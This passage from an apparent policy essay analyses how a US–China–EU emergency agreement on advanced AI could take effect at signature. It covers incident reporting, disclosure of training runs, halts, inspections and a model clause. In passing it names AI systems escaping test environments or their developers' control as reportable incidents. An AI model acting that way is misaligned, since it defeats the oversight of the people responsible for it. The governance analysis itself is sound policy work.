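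Each government described the channel in a single sentence that didn't define an incident or set a deadline for warnings, so the channel looks like a political commitment. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were still establishing it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

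Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent then told CNBC the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is vaguer, saying that Xi urged cooperation to "ensure that AI remains under human control" without mentioning military decisions. A minister's television interview is weak evidence of a binding agreement, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

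The United States also has a domestic arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September. It contains voluntary promises about internal controls and outside auditors, AP reported. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, by Lee and Hedlin, points out that the accord does not require companies to report safety problems to regulators. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is designing ways to report incidents, but it isn't a regulator and cannot impose them.

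The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law has no clause on provisional application. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and needs five consents, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so a fifth consent on 10 March would bring it into force on 1 July. The convention had not met even this low threshold by the end of 2025. Even if it were in force, it would be a poor basis for an emergency agreement, because China took no part in the negotiations and states can exclude activities that protect their national security.

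### What the published drafts leave out

The most detailed draft of an emergency agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. A conference version appeared in July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026).

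The draft bans new AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about three times the 10²⁴ limit.

Two other drafts use the same limit of 10²⁴. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a shorter treaty open to all states. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book on superintelligence, is an earlier version of the MIRI text. It has a 15-member council, whereas the council in the MIRI text initially consists of the United States and China.

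| | Miotti | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | After ratification and a 60-day wait | Closing articles set no threshold | No article on it |
| Provisional application | Not among the listed subjects | Not in the closing articles | No article on it |
| Withdrawal | In the same article as ratification | 12 months' notice | 12 months' notice |
| Emergency change to a threshold | None; parties review thresholds at least yearly | The director-general can act at once for 30 days, then a council majority decides | The director-general can act at once for 30 days, then the United States and China must both agree |

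MIRI's *Summary* describes all fifteen articles of the 2025 draft, and none covers how the agreement would take effect. The omission is understandable in an illustrative text, and the people who wrote the earlier version say they are not experts in international law. But several of the rules depend on the date the agreement takes effect. For example, governments have 120 days from entry into force to register their large chip clusters and move them into monitored sites.

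The date of entry into force also determines which limit applies to a model. Any further training of a model that existed before that date counts as "post-training", which has a stricter limit of 10²³ operations. If governments signed in March and the agreement entered into force in December, a company could train a very large model in the summer without breaking the agreement. It could keep the model, although it could not train it much further. Signature would therefore give companies a reason to train large models before the limits applied, which is a strong argument for starting at least some limits early.

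Provisional application would also weaken the draft's exit rule. A "Party" that withdraws must give a year's notice and, during that year, move its large chip clusters into approved control or permanently disable them. If governments agreed to apply the draft provisionally without adding terms for leaving, a state could argue that it was not yet a party. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, it could then leave simply by giving notice and keep its chips.

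The emergency power over thresholds is better designed. If a new training method made small runs dangerous, the director-general could lower the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations. The old limit would return after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved the change. However, a company halfway through a run of 5 × 10²³ operations would have to stop at once, so each government would need a domestic law letting it enforce the new limit immediately.

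### Five duties and the law that already exists

Suppose the United States, China and the EU sign an agreement on 1 March 2027 that requires them to report incidents, disclose large training runs, halt runs above a threshold, admit inspectors to data centres and fund a joint body. The table shows what they could start that day.

| Duty | Could start on signature | Would have to wait |
|---|---|---|
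| Report incidents | Warnings based on what governments know | A federal duty on US companies to tell their government |
| Disclose training runs | Government runs, and company runs that governments can lawfully learn about | Full disclosure by US companies |
| Halt runs | Government runs | Halts at private US companies |
| Admit inspectors | Government sites, and private sites whose owners agree | Entry against an owner's wishes |
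| Fund a joint body | Staff, offices and money already approved | New money |

#### Reporting incidents

A US president needs no new statute to warn Beijing about something his officials know. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authority, but a useful warning can usually leave them out. For example, a hospital under attack from an AI agent needs to know how the agent gets in, but not how its developer trained it.

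The harder problem is that the US government may not know about AI safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Lee and Hedlin report that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report them to the government, and that bills to change this have stalled in Congress. Some states have their own laws, such as California's, which requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency.

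China's government has broad authority over its technology companies and already requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents. Lee and Hedlin nonetheless argue that leading companies in both countries do not provide the information the new channel would need. Several Chinese agencies share responsibility for AI, so an incident report might reach an office with no connection to the channel.

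The EU is better prepared because its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission. The Commission can share confidential information with foreign regulators only under an arrangement that keeps it confidential, so negotiators should have one ready to sign on the same day as the agreement.

Provisional application suits this reporting duty well, and most of it would still apply under a limitation clause. The agreement should list the events that governments must report, such as an AI system escaping a test environment or someone stealing a powerful model. Otherwise governments could dispute what counts as serious, as they could under the Notification Convention. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a government to acknowledge another's concern about a suspected violation within 36 hours and answer it within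 five days. Negotiators could extend this procedure to unreported incidents.

#### Disclosing training runs

The draft by Scher and colleagues requires developers to give the joint body supervised access to all their training code and data before a monitored run starts. That is far too much to require on the day of signature. Developers could instead begin by filing a basic notice with their name and the run's location, start date and expected number of operations.

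The EU already collects some of this information. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ operations in training. That is ten times the level at which MIRI would ban a run and a thousand times the level at which it would start monitoring. The EU could therefore disclose the largest runs immediately, but only those for models that companies intend to sell or offer in Europe.

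In the United States, President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act requiring companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked it in January 2025. A president could try this again if Congress had kept the Act's temporary powers in force, though companies might challenge it in court. Without those powers, the US government could disclose only its own runs and whatever companies volunteered. Chinese companies must register generative AI services before offering them to the public, but China's government would have to ask for information earlier to give notice of a run before it starts.

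A general clause limiting provisional application to what is not inconsistent with domestic law would work badly here. The United States would argue that it owed no information about private training runs because it had no power to demand it. But on the Dutch Supreme Court's reading in the Yukos case, lacking a power is not an inconsistency with domestic law, so the United States would break the agreement by failing to provide the information. A duty to share only what a government has, or can lawfully get, avoids this argument.

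#### Halting runs

Each government could stop its own training runs on the day it signed. But private companies conduct most of the largest runs, and no US statute clearly lets the president stop one. Export controls do not ordinarily limit how an American company uses chips at home, and emergency economic powers mainly concern dealings with foreigners. If the president tried to stop a run on his own authority, the company would rely on the Supreme Court's 1952 steel mills ruling.

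EU law has a similar gap. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but the AI Act generally does not apply to research and development before a model reaches the market. China's government could probably stop a training run fastest, because it has wide administrative power over companies and faces little political resistance.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments would have to legislate. They cite the laws that the US Congress passed, after ratification, to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. They also suggest that the US government could centralise chips by using its power to take private property for public purposes. It would have to compensate the owners and would still need authority and money from Congress.

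#### Admitting inspectors

The United States could open government sites, such as the Department of Energy's supercomputer centres, and any private data centre whose owner agreed. If an owner refused, the same warrant rule would apply as for private laboratories, and the United States could rely on a limitation clause. It could still offer records or remote checks in place of a visit.

China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. The government could give that approval, but a general right for foreign inspectors might need the consent of the legislature's Standing Committee. In the EU, the Commission can examine a general-purpose model, but national law mostly governs entry to a data centre. If the agreement required compulsory visits in Europe, the member states might have to ratify it too,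 which can take years, as it has for the EU's trade agreement with Canada.

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours. But the executive council must first approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States and China, which both sit on the council, could each block an inspection on their own territory. The earlier draft required only a majority of fifteen members, which would have made inspections easier to order but the treaty much harder for both countries to accept.

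#### Funding a joint body

The United States can send staff and lend offices more easily than it can promise money. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of its main AI testing agency at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. If the joint body cost as much as the British institute and the United States paid half, it would owe about $45 million a year, three times the agency's budget, and Congress would almost certainly have to approve new money.

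China and the EU could contribute from funds they had already approved for a suitable purpose. A body that relied on borrowed staff could begin within days, as GATT's did, but its members could recall them in a dispute. Such a body would be adequate for passing on warnings but poorly suited to inspecting a rival's data centres.

### Why a halt has to bind both sides at once

A country can report incidents alone and lose little, but it may lose its lead if it halts its most advanced training alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement that bound only the United States for longer than that could give China the lead without stopping the dangerous work.

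Applying the halt from signature with a limitation clause could have roughly this result, but with the countries reversed. If the clause excused governments that lacked the necessary powers, China would have to stop its companies while the United States waited for Congress, so China would have little reason to sign. Without that excuse, the United States would be in breach as soon as an American company refused to stop. The oil-sharing agreement survived a similar imbalance because no country had to share oil, but an AI halt would have to work from the first day.

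Easy exit makes the problem worse, though how much worse depends on what governments have to give up. A company that pauses a training run can save its progress and continue later, so both countries could return to roughly where they were after a thirty-day halt. Moving chips into monitored sites or disabling them is harder to undo, so a country that did either would be badly exposed if the other withdrew a week later.

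The one-year notice period for withdrawal in the draft by Scher and colleagues would offer more protection. But few governments would accept a rule that made them surrender their chips if they left an agreement their legislature had never approved, so a long notice period fits a ratified agreement better.

Existing mistrust adds to these difficulties. The United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chips days before the Shenzhen meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts expected the new curbs to strain relations. Trump would also need Democratic votes in the Senate for a treaty. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that his party had just suffered losses in the midterm elections.

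A UN Security Council resolution could bind the United States and China on the day it was adopted, as one bound Syria in 2013. The two countries would have to agree on its terms because each can veto it, as can Russia, France and Britain. Even if it passed, it would not give the US president new power over American companies.

The best shortcut for a halt is therefore a low threshold for entry into force that requires only the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. The halt could start as soon as both had consented and had laws to enforce it. Until then, they could announce a short pause as a political commitment, stop their own training runs and ask companies to do the same. That could help in an emergency, but neither government could be sure that the other's companies would comply.

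### A model clause

The following clause assumes that Articles 1 to 5 contain the five duties in the order above.

> **Application from signature.** (1) Once the United States and China have both signed, each signatory shall apply Articles 1 and 2 provisionally and shall share the required information that its government holds or can obtain under existing law. (2) From the same day, each signatory shall admit inspectors under Article 4 to sites its government controls and to private sites whose owners agree. Under Article 5, it shall provide staff, premises and any money its legislature has already approved. (3) A signatory may refuse to do what its law forbids if that law was in force when it signed and it lists the law with the depositary within 30 days of signing. No other domestic law excuses a failure to perform. (4) Article 3 does not apply provisionally. It enters into force for the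 United States and China on the same day, once each has consented to be bound and certified that its law allows it to halt private training runs. (5) Within 60 days of signing, each signatory shall submit this agreement, and any legislation it needs, to its legislature. (6) Provisional application ends for a signatory when the agreement enters into force for it, 30 days after it gives notice that it is leaving, or one year after it signs, whichever comes first. The signatories may extend that year once, by six months. (7) A state that leaves shall continue to protect confidential information it received and shall report incidents that began before it left. Only states may bring claims under this article.

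Under paragraph 1, neither of the two main powers takes on duties while the other delays. The paragraph also excuses a government from providing information it cannot lawfully obtain, but the government must use the legal authority it has. It cannot avoid a report by declining to ask a company for details that the law entitles it to demand.

The disadvantage is that countries with weak reporting laws would have to report less. At first, the EU would probably disclose more than the United States. This imbalance seems tolerable for reports, because one country's warning is useful even if another has less to share.

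Under paragraph 2, inspections and funding start only to the extent that governments can carry them out immediately. Early visits would reveal little about secret projects, since a government is unlikely to hide one at a site it has agreed to open. But they would let inspectors test their methods and give both sides experience of handling confidential information.

The list in paragraph 3 replaces a general formula like the one in the Energy Charter Treaty. The United States would list the Trade Secrets Act and the constitutional limits on searches, and China would probably list its rules on state secrets and data. Thirty days should be enough to prepare the list because only a few duties apply early. The cut-off date, borrowed from GATT, prevents a government from using a later secrecy law to excuse withholding information. A government might still list very broad laws, but the other governments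 would see this within a month and could respond by sharing less or leaving.

Paragraph 4 excludes the halt from provisional application. Before the halt starts, each country must certify that its law allows it to stop a company, since ratification alone would not prove this. This gives each legislature control over the hardest duty, but it also means either country could delay the halt indefinitely by not passing the law.

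Paragraph 5 sets a deadline only for submission, because governments cannot control when a legislature votes. The end date in paragraph 6 prevents the open-ended provisional application that Russia had under the Energy Charter Treaty. If all three signed on 1 March 2027, they would have to list their laws by 31 March and submit the agreement by 30 April. Provisional application would end on 1 March 2028, or on 1 September 2028 with the extension.

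A fixed end date could cut off binding reports at a bad moment. The incident channel announced in September 2026 does not depend on the new agreement, so it would reduce that danger if it were working by then. Leaving requires thirty days' notice, half as long as under the oil-sharing agreement. This is enough time to return borrowed staff and settle unfinished reports, and it would still let a new majority end the arrangement quickly.

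Under paragraph 7, a government that leaves must still report any incident it hid before leaving. The rule on claims prevents companies from using the clause to sue for damages, as the Yukos shareholders did under the Energy Charter Treaty. It would not stop a company from challenging its own government in a domestic court.

### Starting with reporting alone

Washington and Beijing could keep the agreement simple by promising only to report incidents and announce large training runs. They could begin almost at once, with little money and no foreign inspectors at private sites, and would lose little if the arrangement failed. Officials would also learn whom to call and how far to trust the answers, which would help them negotiate anything harder. Lee and Hedlin expect both countries to take a long time to reach binding, verifiable agreements. Even MIRI's suggested path puts communication channels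 and advance notice of training runs before limits on training.

The main objection is that a report does not stop a dangerous training run. After Chernobyl, a prompt warning would have given neighbouring countries time to protect people before the fallout arrived. An AI system that escaped its developer's control could cross a border in seconds, and a warning might come too late to help. Advance notice of a run would come sooner, but it would not give the other government a right to stop it. *If Anyone Builds It* advises against starting with small steps and leaving a halt for later, arguing that the situation is already out of hand.

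A working hotline also creates a political risk, because leaders could point to it as proof that they had dealt with the problem and then lose interest in limits, much as GATT's members put up with its exemption for old laws.

Reporting is still worth starting first, because many incidents will be serious without being fatal and governments can learn from them. But the objection is right about the worst case. If officials believed a company was weeks away from training a model nobody could control, reports would not be enough, and signing a treaty, by whatever procedure, would not give an American president the power to stop the company. Congress would have to pass an emergency law, or the company would have to agree to stop.

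The US Congress could authorise the president in advance to halt training runs above a set limit, but only while China was bound to do the same and inspectors could check. It did something similar for the International Energy Program in 1975. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress could pass a matching law. If both laws were in place before negotiations began, the two governments could start a halt on the day they signed.
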